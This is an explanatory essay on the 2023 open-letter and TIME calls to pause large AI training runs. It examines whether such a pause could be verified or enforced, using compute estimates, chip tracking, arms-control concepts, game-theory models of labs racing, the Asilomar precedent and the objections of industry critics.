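# The 2023 calls to pause giant AI experiments and the charge that a pause could not be enforced

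## The two proposals of March 2023 and how they were to be enforced

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter whose main demand was that every AI laboratory stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. On 29 March 2023, as the letter was reaching the press, TIME published a response by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought the letter far too weak. Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite worldwide halt, with governments ready to bomb any data center that broke it.

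Neither kind of halt happened. Many people in industry, universities and government had argued from the start that no halt could work, because nobody could enforce one and China would ignore it. That objection contains at least four separate claims, which challenge the two proposals on different points.

### GPT-4 and the training run

OpenAI had announced GPT-4 about two weeks before the letter came out. GPT-4 takes in text and images and writes text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put the model's score on a simulated bar exam in the top tenth of test takers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom tenth.

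A training run is the computation that produces such a model. The model begins as a huge set of more or less random numbers. Software feeds it text, has it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), measures how far off the prediction was, and adjusts the numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. It repeats this over a large share of the text on the internet. Engineers count the arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them roughly one addition or multiplication. People in this debate call the total "compute".

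OpenAI withheld the total computation used to train GPT-4, along with the model's size and the hardware, citing competition and safety. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates the total at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and labels the figure low-precision. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of the period, peaks at about 3 × 10^14 operations a second, so a single chip would need more than 2,000 years. The actual run took 90 to 100 days, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). Finishing in that time would take something like 20,000 chips, enough to fill a building, if they ran at perhaps 40 percent of their peak. The chips also need a fast network because they constantly exchange results. People call such a group a GPU cluster, after the graphics processing units from which AI chips descend.

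*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the buildings that house these clusters as covering up to several football fields, costing up to several billion dollars, and needing a lot of power and cooling. Most schemes for enforcing a pause rely on the size of these facilities. A government can look for a building this large, and it can stop a buyer from getting the chips. It is much harder to detect or withhold an algorithm, or a finished model that fits on a few disks.

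### The letter

The operative part of the letter is three sentences long, and almost every phrase in it later caused trouble.

The letter is addressed first to "all AI labs", meaning companies and research groups rather than states. The pause would cover only training, so labs could keep selling and refining their existing models and doing research. The institute said it wanted a step back from "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models", not a pause on AI development in general.

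The limit, "more powerful than GPT-4", was not defined by a number. On the day the letter was published, Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that it left "power" undefined. Two days later, the Future of Life Institute suggested total computation as a proxy in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), but did not specify a threshold. Because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's compute, a rival that wanted to comply could only have guessed the threshold.

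The pause was also to be "public and verifiable". A lab could make its pause public by announcing it, but "verifiable" implies that outsiders can check, and the institute did not say how they would. Kahn noted this gap, as did *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, Wired's report of the same week. The closest thing to a method appears later in the letter, in a list of institutions that developers and policymakers should build "in parallel" with the pause. The list includes oversight and tracking of "large pools of computational capability", along with new regulators, auditing, watermarks for AI output and liability for harm. The systems that might have been used to check the pause were therefore to be built while it was already under way. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, more or less conceded this when the six months ran out. In the Future of Life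 Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), he said that "the steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now", referring to society's means to halt AI development.

The pause was also meant to "include all key actors". The institute did not name them, and the wording leaves it unclear whether their participation was a hope or a condition. If four labs had stopped and a fifth had refused, a reluctant company among the four could have read the phrase as freeing it from the pause.

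If labs cannot arrange a pause quickly, the letter calls for governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". It does not specify which governments, under what law or with what penalty, and it does not mention a treaty. A moratorium by one government would ordinarily apply only to companies under its jurisdiction.

The pause was to last at least six months. During it, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors and strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". An early draft of the letter also said that GPT-5 was in training. OpenAI, the lab closest to the letter's threshold, told Wired that it was not training GPT-5 and so, by its own account, had no such run to stop.

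The letter is dated 22 March 2023. The institute embargoed it for about a week, but it got out somewhat early when someone shared it on social media. Kahn counted over 1,100 signatures on the morning of 29 March, including those of Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. By that Friday, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* put the count above 1,800, while Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, put it above 30,000 on the same day. A backlog most likely explains the difference, since the institute had tightened its checks after pranksters added false names. The total was 31,810 in August 2026, so if the newsletter's figure was right, nearly everyone who ever signed did so within days.

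The labs did not stop. A year later, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that "if anything they have sped up". By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with an estimated 10^25 FLOP or more, a threshold about half of GPT-4's figure.

### The TIME article

Yudkowsky granted that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, and he respected the people who had signed. He held back his own name because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little to deal with it. Much of his argument is about time. The field had needed more than sixty years to get from its founding ideas to GPT-4. Making a smarter-than-human system safe could easily take half as long, he thought, which means thirty years or so, and a failure at the first real attempt would leave nobody alive to try again. If that is right, six months buys almost nothing. (If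 it is wrong, most of what follows looks wildly out of proportion, and many readers took it that way.)

Yudkowsky's list of measures began with an "indefinite and worldwide" halt to all new large training runs, with no exemption for governments or militaries. He considered exempting systems trained only on biology problems, but said he would drop that exemption if it complicated matters. He also called for shutting down existing large GPU clusters.

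He also wanted a ceiling on the compute that anyone may use to train a system, to be lowered over the years because algorithms improve. A later developer can reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed ceiling permits stronger models every year. Growth in hardware also makes a ceiling harder to police. Lee calculates that by December 2025 one Microsoft site in Atlanta could carry out 23 runs of GPT-4's size in a month. An operator with that much capacity could hide a forbidden run among its ordinary business, which is one argument for closing clusters as well as capping runs.

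Besides the ceiling, Yudkowsky calls for immediate agreements between states, to keep the forbidden work from moving abroad, and for tracking every GPU sold. Finally, he writes that if intelligence shows a country outside the agreement building a GPU cluster, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and nuclear-armed members should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. That passage drew an outcry, and within two days Yudkowsky had added a note that he meant conventional strikes, not the first use of nuclear weapons.

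In the same note, Yudkowsky wrote that a plan requiring every country to sign voluntarily would not be viable, so a coalition would have to be ready to use force against countries that stayed out. He did not expect governments to adopt any of this.

The two proposals therefore relied on different means of enforcement. The institute wanted a handful of companies to stop by agreement, with governments as a fallback, while Yudkowsky started with states and wanted their armed forces to back the rule. An objection that defeats one proposal may not apply to the other. For instance, it makes little sense to accuse Yudkowsky of forgetting countries that would refuse to sign, since the most notorious line in his article is about them.

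### Detecting a breach and doing something about it

Arms control specialists have long distinguished verification from enforcement. Verification is finding out whether a party is keeping an agreement, while enforcement is making a party comply or penalizing it for a breach that has been found. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines its mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. It leaves out enforcement as a separate matter.

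In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider two kinds of violation an inspector might look for: unauthorised training, such as a run above a set number of FLOP, and unauthorised data centers. The letter would have prohibited only the first. Yudkowsky's plan would prohibit both, which would make inspection easier because a large new building with its own power supply is visible from outside, while a training run inside a lawful data center is not.

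Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, explained why detection alone is not enough. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of discovery will not deter a government tempted to cheat unless it also fears that the consequences will outweigh the gains. His 1961 article "After Detection—What?", which Roberts (2001) summarises in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, divided the possible military responses into two kinds. Restorative measures put the injured side back where it would have been without the agreement. They deter poorly because a government that cheats gains if it is not caught and loses nothing if it is, which Iklé described as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures leave the government worse off than if it had complied.

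The letter contains no provision for a lab that joins the pause, secretly starts a larger run in the second month, and is found out by the others in the fifth. Presumably the others would go back to training, which is a restorative response in Iklé's terms, and the cheat would keep its three-month lead. An air strike is the opposite extreme, because it destroys what the cheat hoped to profit from. It still works as a deterrent only if somebody can find the data center in time and the builder believes that the bombers will come.

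### Four charges

Critics in 2023 seldom kept these objections separate. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, told an interviewer in early April that he did not understand who could stop, whether every country would agree to stop, "and why to stop", as Fortune (2023) reported. According to the Reuters text of the interview, which ThePrint carried, he added that a pause would be complicated to enforce. Answering one of these objections does not answer the others, so this section names each one and gives an example with invented speakers.

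The first charge is that a pause is *unverifiable*, meaning that nobody could detect a breach. On this view, a lab could spread the forbidden training run over a dozen rented warehouses and no inspector would ever know. This is a claim about engineering and intelligence work, and much of it can be tested.

In the strict sense, a pause is *unenforceable* if people can see a breach but cannot stop it or punish whoever is responsible. An example would be a data center whose owners don't care that others have satellite pictures of it. In everyday use, the word covers all four charges, which causes much of the confusion.

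Another charge is that a pause is *infeasible*, meaning that the parties who matter would never agree to it. An example is the claim that "Washington and Beijing will not put their names to this." Evidence about inspection methods bears on this charge only indirectly. The charge depends on how governments and companies see their interests, which can change.

Finally, a pause may be *undesirable* even if everyone kept to it. Someone might argue, for example, that it would delay the medicines that better models would help us find. Somebody who thinks this has no reason to want the other three problems solved. A narrower version of the charge is that the pause itself might be worth having, but policing it would do more damage than the AI.

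The charges partly depend on one another. No one can punish a breach that no one has detected, so a pause that cannot be verified at all is mostly unenforceable too. Prevention is the exception, because a state that keeps chips from a developer stops the training run without having to detect it. Feasibility also depends partly on verification, because a government will sign more readily if it can check whether the other side is complying. Scher and Thiergart think good verification could help bring about agreements.

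Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the company Landing AI, wrote on the day of the letter's release that there was no realistic way to carry out the moratorium unless governments enforced it. According to Kahn, Ng then said that it would be "awful innovation policy" for governments to pause technologies they do not understand. He objected to government enforcement as bad policy but left open the possibility that governments could enforce a pause.

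## The advocates' case that a pause could hold

In its FAQ of 31 March, the Future of Life Institute explained why it thought the labs might pause voluntarily, whereas Ng assumed they would stop only if governments made them. The institute wrote that only "a very small pool of actors" could train anything beyond GPT-4, so few parties had to agree, and they could measure training computation. It also believed that the companies "themselves would like a pause" but might feel competitive pressure to keep training larger models. A public commitment by all the labs at once would relieve that pressure.

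The claim about numbers was sound in the spring of 2023. Two weeks later, the institute cited an estimate that GPT-4 had taken about 700 percent more computation than the next-largest model. The evidence for the claim about motives was much weaker. The institute pointed to public comments in which leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind acknowledged the risks and called for regulation, but an executive can want regulation without wanting to stop. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio similarly suspected that many people inside the companies were hoping for rules that would level the field, because the less cautious firms had held the advantage since ChatGPT.

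Some of the letter's other signatories saw the labs the same way. For *Why They're Worried*, an MIT course paper, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signatories, heard back from 37 and interviewed 21. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told them that the companies had no interest in destroying the world but probably would not pause, partly because they did not trust one another to pause too. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious". If Kuipers was right, part of the obstacle was mistrust, which inspection and public promises can reduce.

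### Tracking the chips

The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause*, a policy paper dated 12 April 2023, proposed some of the mechanisms that the letter had left out. Because governments can measure computing power and only a few companies make the advanced chips, the institute recommended that governments require developers to complete a full risk assessment before using large amounts of computing power for AI.

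Three kinds of monitoring would support the rule. Governments would monitor how data centers on their territory used computing power. Chip suppliers and cloud companies would have to verify the identities of their large customers, as banks do. And the chips' firmware, the basic software built into them, would alert regulators to an unauthorised large training run. The institute took this last idea from Yonadav Shavit, a researcher at Harvard.

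The institute also described gaps in the existing law. The United States had required export licences for many of these components since 2022, but only for certain destinations, so nobody was tracking the chips that accumulated inside the country. Chinese companies had got round the controls by renting computing power from cloud providers.

Most of these measures are for verification, though the permit requirement would prevent an unapproved training run outright. The Future of Life Institute also wanted national AI agencies with enforcement powers, so by mid-April it was asking for much of what Ng had said a moratorium would need. But all of these were national regulations, and the institute left coordination through an international body for "eventually". It conceded that governments might not put the regulations in place within six months, and argued that a pause would "hold the moving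 target still" while they tried.

### Who was supposed to enforce it

The letter's best-known scientific supporters did not expect the companies to police themselves for long. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped draft the letter, wrote in April 2023 that governments must step in if the big technology firms refused to see the risks, according to *AI has much to offer humanity* (2023), a summary by his institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI. In a World Economic Forum podcast that year, he blamed decades of industry lobbying for making governments "so afraid to actually pass a law". He took aviation as his model, where developers may not release a system unless they can make it follow the rules. Such a requirement would apply to the release of AI systems rather than to their training, which the letter sought to pause.

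Bengio called the hope that the companies would slow down "slim" and looked to national law, then to treaties like those on nuclear weapons. *Is the letter calling for a pause on AI an impossible ask?*, in Fast Company Middle East, offers less hope for national law. It points out that the proposal relied on the US government to define and enforce a moratorium, when Congress had not managed to pass even a broad privacy law for social media users.

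Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and the institute's president, gave the fullest answer in an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*. Each government would first make sure it could restrain its own companies, since private firms do most of the research in China as well as in the West. It would do so out of self-interest, because no government wants a company on its soil to build something that could overthrow it. The governments would negotiate with each other only after that, much as Washington and Moscow had done over nuclear war. This order has an advantage over Yudkowsky's plan because no state has to coerce another in the early stages.

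Tegmark thought the hardware made a pause practical to enforce. He compared large GPU clusters to plutonium and enriched uranium because few companies produce the clusters, and the sites draw megawatts and are visible from space. When Albergotti asked about smaller and more efficient models, Tegmark admitted that this advantage would not last. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so in principle a machine could do comparable work with far less hardware than the labs were using. Counting chips would therefore work only for a while, which is why Yudkowsky wanted a limit on computing power that would be lowered over time.

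### Two games

The institute's remark about competitive pressure is a game theory argument, although the institute did not call it one. In a simple version, two labs, A and B, must each decide whether to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. The invented numbers below show how much each lab likes each outcome, with A's figure first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
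| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A by one point in either case, and B is in the same position, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3. Verification alone doesn't change this, because A would still prefer 4 to 3 even with conclusive proof that B had paused.

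A penalty can change A's mind, as Iklé argued of governments. If a lab that races has a chance q of being caught and losing F points, pausing becomes the better choice once q × F is greater than 1. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the penalty has to be more than 4, the most a cheating lab could hope to gain.

The other game differs in two numbers. Joint restraint now pays 4, and racing alone pays 3.

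| Assurance game | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A wants to do whatever B does. If A thinks B will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p to A, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Pausing is therefore better when p is above one half. The pause can hold without punishment if verification gives each lab enough evidence that the other has stopped. If the labs distrust each other, both will still race, and neither will have a reason to stop first.

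If the payoff for pausing alone is 0 instead of 1, because the lab that falls behind goes out of business, A needs to be more than two-thirds confident that the other lab will pause. The required confidence also rises with the number of rivals, which is why the "very small pool of actors" matters. Suppose one defector is enough to spoil the pause and the labs decide independently. A lab with four rivals must then think each is about 84 percent likely to pause for the chance that all four pause to reach one half. With twenty rivals, the figure is about 97 percent.

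Real labs would also make the choice again every month, which makes the prisoner's dilemma less severe. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that in a repeated game the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation, so the payoffs come to look more like those of an assurance game (also called a stag hunt). Suppose the payoffs in the first table arrive monthly. A secret racer gains a point for each month it escapes notice and loses a point for each month after the others find out and start racing too. In a six-month pause, a lab comes out ahead by cheating if it stays hidden for more than half of the time left when it starts. A lab that cheats from the start of the second month and is found out at the start of the fifth gains three points and loses two, for a net gain of one. A short pause with a known end is a weak deterrent because a lab caught near the end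 has little left to lose, and Yudkowsky's indefinite halt does better in this respect.

### Which game the two sides thought they were in

Tegmark clearly had in mind the assurance game, or a game that favours restraint even more. "It doesn't matter whether you're American or Chinese once you're extinct," he told Albergotti. Madhav's *The case for halting AI development* summarises a podcast in which Tegmark spoke, and a reader who commented on the summary wrote that he called the contest a "suicide race" rather than an arms race. Russell said in a statement printed in the institute's policy paper that it was in no country's interest for any country to release AI systems "we cannot control". If winning the race is nearly as bad as losing it, no country's best outcome is to race while the others hold back.

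Critics usually described a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) summarises the objection that states might be better off if all of them stopped, but each has a reason to defect. The popular version, quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post that rejects it, is that if we don't build it, they will. That slogan is ambiguous because a player who is certain that the other side will race should race in both games. Someone who repeats it may believe that the payoffs reward defection, in which case only penalties help, or may have a very low estimate of p, which better inspection could raise.

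Later theorists have mostly tried to work out when one game turns into the other. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is so dangerous for the winner that states are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. This game has two stable outcomes, with both states cooperating or both defecting. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), rank the four outcomes in the same order as the second table above.

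Roussel and colleagues, who include Aguirre, one of the advocates, quantify the change. In their model, two states each choose to pause or to race for superintelligence. A state that wins after racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the system, which would ruin both states, while a state that wins after pausing has no such risk. The model measures the harm of ruin, C, relative to the value of a safe win, which is set at 1. Racing improves a state's odds of winning by an amount that depends on how uncertain the technology is.

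In the paper's formulas, two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with low uncertainty will each race, even if the other pauses, when C, the harm from losing control relative to the value of victory, is below about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 they are in an assurance game, where each prefers to pause if the other does. Above 8.9 each would pause even if the other raced. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the prize, the lower threshold falls to about 0.8. A government that considers losing control three times as bad as victory is good is therefore open to a mutual pause, while one that weighs the two about equally in a winner-takes-all contest is not. The 15 percent figure is the paper's reading of expert surveys, and a different figure would shift the thresholds.

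The outcome depends on what each player believes C to be, and they may not agree. If A sees an assurance game and B sees a prisoner's dilemma, B races, and A, knowing this, races too, so one unconvinced party is enough to start a race. The same paper also raises a problem for the institute's account of the labs. Roussel and colleagues think that the 2023 letter, which warned about labs cutting corners on safety to ship products faster, described a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the only stable outcome. The joint promise that the FAQ offers as a remedy suits an assurance game instead.

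Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, drop the assumption that anyone cares about humanity and model two firms that want only profit. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and whenever the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would end their profits for good. When that risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, only pacing can last, in which the leader waits for safety research to catch up. In the middle range, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. The FAQ assumed roughly this middle range.

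Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can develop a model in secret for some time, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking the arrangement more tempting. A public promise of the kind the institute wanted does nothing about this unless outsiders can check what the labs are developing.

### The Asilomar precedent

The institute's FAQ cited a precedent for a pause, the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genes from different organisms. It is the advocates' best historical case, although the FAQ is unclear about the order of events. The halt came before the conference, which in effect ended it.

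The biochemist Paul Berg had postponed some of his experiments after a colleague warned that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect laboratory workers. In April 1974 he met a small group of scientists at MIT, and they wrote an open letter, which *Science* published on 26 July. They asked for a halt to the experiments they thought most dangerous, which Time's *Doomsday* lists as those involving animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but the voluntary moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, that the work could go on under strict guidelines. The halt had lasted about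 seven months, close to the length of the pause the Future of Life Institute asked for.

No law required scientists to comply, as legislators proposed several controls during the 1970s but passed none. The National Library of Medicine attributes compliance with the guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health issued in 1976 to scientists' sense of professional duty and their habit of taking advice from the agency's committees. The agency also funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its money. The same pressures presumably applied during the earlier halt, when a biologist who ignored Berg's letter risked her reputation among the people who would review her next grant application.

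The AI labs of 2023 had no such funder; their money came from investors and customers, who were paying for better models. Berg's group also asked for much less than the letter did. A biologist could put off a few kinds of experiment and carry on with the rest of her work, whereas the letter's pause applied to the product that the leading labs were competing to build. And in 1974 the people doing the experiments were the most exposed to the danger, which gave them a personal reason for caution.

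The earlier case also involved some commercial interest. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and the biotechnology company Genentech was founded in 1976, after the moratorium had ended. Asilomar shows that researchers in a competitive field can stop together in response to a published request, but it offers little evidence about whether rival companies would do so with billions of dollars at stake.

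### Whether the letter failed

Six months after the letter, Tegmark told Albergotti that the labs' refusal had not surprised him, since he "was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause." He had mainly wanted to make it respectable to ask whether development should slow down, because people had kept quiet for fear of looking like Luddites. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave a similar reason in a statement that the Future of Life Institute published that week. He said he had supported the letter to make experts' fears known and to see how people responded.

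Some evidence from before the six months were up supports this account. Struckman and Kupiec interviewed signatories in the spring of 2023 and found that almost none of them had signed with much hope of a pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anybody had. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". The people who answered were a small and self-selected group, so the finding may not hold for the thousands who signed later. The FAQ also gives some reason to suspect an excuse made after the event, because the institute wrote there that its "central hope" was that the racing companies would pause and coordinate, though it could have hoped for this without expecting it.

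Aguirre's review after one year was harsher about the companies than the FAQ had been. Aguirre wrote that the labs had shown "beyond all doubt" that they put speed and their own competitive advantage first, and that safety would "have to be imposed from the outside". In the terms of the two tables, the institute first treated the labs as players in an assurance game who needed only a promise from one another, but a year later its executive director described a prisoner's dilemma and asked lawmakers for penalties.

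The letter failed as a request to companies. The labs' refusal supports the charge that a pause was infeasible, at least if it relied on voluntary restraint without a government behind it. But the refusal is not evidence that a pause would have broken down once begun. No lab made the joint commitment the FAQ described, so there was no test of whether labs would have cheated or whether outsiders would have noticed.

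A letter written to change minds should be judged by whether it does, and if the game-theoretic argument is right, changing minds could itself help a pause hold. Whether a lab or government faces a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends on how bad it believes an uncontrolled system would be. Persuading it that the danger is greater can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game without a new treaty or inspectors.

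Roussel and colleagues cite 2023 polling in which about 60 percent of respondents supported a six-month pause. Aguirre could point to an American executive order that directed developers to share safety test results with the government, a declaration on AI safety by 28 countries, and the European Union's AI Act. How much of this the letter caused is very hard to say, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were alarming people anyway, and the European law was in draft before the letter. None of the three measures stopped a training run. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, complained six months later of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action".

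## The objection that nobody was in a position to stop everyone

On 31 March 2023, the *Hard Fork* podcast released an interview in which the hosts asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, whether Google would join the pause. Pichai said it was "not fully clear to me how you would do something like that today". When one of the hosts suggested that he could just email his engineers, he replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" In *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development*, Mollman (2023) also quotes him as saying he saw no effective way to pause without governments.

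The FAQ's partial answer was that all the labs should promise together to pause. But somebody has to bring them together and notice if one of them breaks the promise, and in the spring of 2023 nobody had either job. Executives, investors and a White House official all made versions of this objection, though they meant rather different things by it.

### The critics

Bill Gates applied Pichai's doubt to a global pause. *‘It won’t solve the challenges’* (Pringle, 2023) reports that he asked who could stop and whether every country would agree to, and said that "asking one particular group to pause" would not solve the challenges. According to the original Reuters interview, *Bill Gates says calls to pause AI won't 'solve challenges'* (2023), he found it hard to understand how a pause could work globally.

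On 29 March, as the letter was coming out, Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told an Axios conference that people were talking about pulling the plug, "but I'm not sure there is a single plug". Axios reported the remark in *AI's great "pause" debate*. She may have meant that no one person or office could stop every developer. Or she may have meant that AI already ran in so many products that there was no one thing to switch off, which would be true but irrelevant, because the proposed pause did not cover existing products.

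Tim Hwang, the chief executive of FiscalNote, which sells data on regulation, attributed the difficulty to money. Interviewed the same day in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (Meyer, 2023), he described an arms race worth tens of billions of dollars between the largest technology companies, with "too much at stake" in too many countries to reverse it. He also thought it impractical "to tell an entire industry to stop making money". Under the letter's proposal, the labs would have given up their next model, which is not quite the same as ceasing to make money, but Hwang was probably right that investors were paying for that model.

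On 13 April, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an MIT event by video link that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). This complaint is about the design of the pause and leaves open whether a better-designed one could work.

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, was the most hostile critic. At the CogX festival in London in September 2023, he mocked the idea that someone could issue a letter and "every human being is going to stop". Prakash (2023), in *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman dismisses calls to halt AI development as ‘foolish’*, reports that he also wanted AI to go faster. If people had refused to drive until cars had safety belts and crumple zones, he said, they would still be using horses. His other criticisms concerned the motives behind the letter. About a week after it appeared, he suggested to CNBC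 that the call for a slowdown was a cover for self-interest, according to TweakTown's *LinkedIn co-founder comes out against Elon Musk and his mentality towards AI*. His better-known accusation of "virtue signaling" also dates from September, when he told Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) that the people who wrote the letter were claiming to be the only ones who cared about humanity.

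In terms of the four charges, the remarks sort roughly as follows.

| Speaker | Charge | What the speaker granted | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pichai | Infeasible unless governments act | The letter's "spirit" is good, and AI needs regulation | Runs Google, a rival of OpenAI |
| Gates | Infeasible, hard to enforce, perhaps undesirable | AI needs "rules of the road" | Co-founded Microsoft, which put $10 billion into OpenAI in January 2023 |
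| Hwang | Infeasible | The letter's concerns are valid | FiscalNote let ChatGPT draw on its data |
| Prabhakar | Unenforceable, on one reading | Nothing specific | Government official |
| Altman | None of the four directly; the limit is in the wrong place or too vague | Safety standards must rise with ability | Runs OpenAI |
| Hoffman | Infeasible and undesirable | AI can be an existential risk | Co-founded the AI company Inflection and invested early in OpenAI |

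The critics in the table objected that there were no inspectors to enforce a pause and nobody to send them. None of them argued that a lab could hide a forbidden training run from inspectors.

### Aim and means

Pichai, Hwang and Altman disputed the means much more than the aim. Pichai allowed that it was possible for AI to destroy humanity. Altman told the MIT audience that he really agreed with parts of the letter's "thrust", according to Fox News' *Elon Musk to Tucker Carlson*. At the end of May he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Fortune (2023) noted that this statement was hardly more nuanced than the letter he had criticised. But the statement didn't ask anyone to stop, so a person could consistently sign it and reject the pause.

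Gates and Hoffman went further and questioned the case for pausing. Gates asked "why to stop" and spoke of huge benefits. Hoffman didn't want a pause, even an enforceable one. In *Reid Hoffman confronts the AI critics*, a Masters of Scale podcast from later in 2023, he explained why he had not signed the statement on extinction. He granted that AI could be an existential risk but expected it to help with climate change and future pandemics, and he thought critics who dwelt on the dangers were delaying medical help for people who have no doctor.

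Most of these people stood to lose money from a pause, which is a reason to check what they said. Much of it is easy to check, such as whether any regulator could halt a training run in March 2023, and the answer does not depend on the speaker's interests. Those interests matter more where outsiders have to take the speaker's word, for instance about how much a company would lose by stopping, or whether it would stop if its rivals did. Some of the letter's supporters also had interests at stake. Elon Musk's company Tesla was developing robots and self-driving cars, and Pringle noted that it was unclear whether Tesla would pause any of its own AI work.

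### The argument in five steps

None of the critics set out the whole argument, but their remarks fit together into one that is stronger than any of them alone.

1. Nobody had authority over all the developers.
2. Nobody had an agreed measure of "more powerful than GPT-4".
3. Nobody was inspecting training runs.
4. Nobody could penalise a lab that broke the pause.
5. A lab that stopped before its rivals would fall behind them.

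The first four steps mean that no lab could count on the others to stop. The fifth step is needed because, if labs lost nothing by stopping alone, they could have stopped one at a time without a regulator.

The first four steps were true, or very nearly true, of March 2023. The fifth was a prediction about a market. But people who called the pause unenforceable often seemed to mean something larger, that nobody could ever supply what was missing. At every step, that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence, because the lack of something in 2023 doesn't show that it could never be created.

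#### Authority

No international body licensed AI training in March 2023, and American law did not require a licence. The Future of Life Institute complained in its April policy paper that the United States required no outside risk assessment before a company deployed a powerful system. The federal framework for managing AI risk was voluntary, and it allowed a company to accept the risks it created for everyone else.

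The advocates replied that the relevant developers were few. They could have added that most of these were American companies, so that one government could have reached the greater part of the field. The letter also turned to governments if the labs failed to arrange a pause quickly. On this point Pichai and the institute were closer than the headlines suggested: both thought governments might have to act, but Pichai wanted them involved from the start and the institute held them in reserve. (Andrew Ng also believed that only governments could enforce a pause, and opposed it partly for that reason.)

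Axios doubted that any government would enforce a pause, citing political gridlock in Washington and geopolitical pressure. Six months later, Anthony Aguirre told Axios that China required companies to get approval for products such as chatbots, which he took as proof that governments can slow the release of AI if they want to. The example only partly fits, because a government that controls releases may still let training go ahead.

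Governments are also limited by their jurisdiction, and legislation is slow. The Future of Life Institute admitted in its FAQ that the wider measures in the letter would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". So the labs would have had to begin the pause, and perhaps finish it, before anyone had authority over them.

#### Measure

At the Axios conference, Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, complained that there were "no literal proposals in the actual moratorium". The letter did propose several new institutions, but his criticism was fair when applied to the limit itself.

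The institute's reply, that total computation could stand in for capability, had a precedent at OpenAI. The month before the letter, OpenAI wrote that the most advanced efforts might at some point need to agree to limit how fast the compute used for new models grew. The Future of Life Institute quoted this in the letter and replied, "That point is now." Altman's company had therefore already put forward a measure when he complained about missing nuance.

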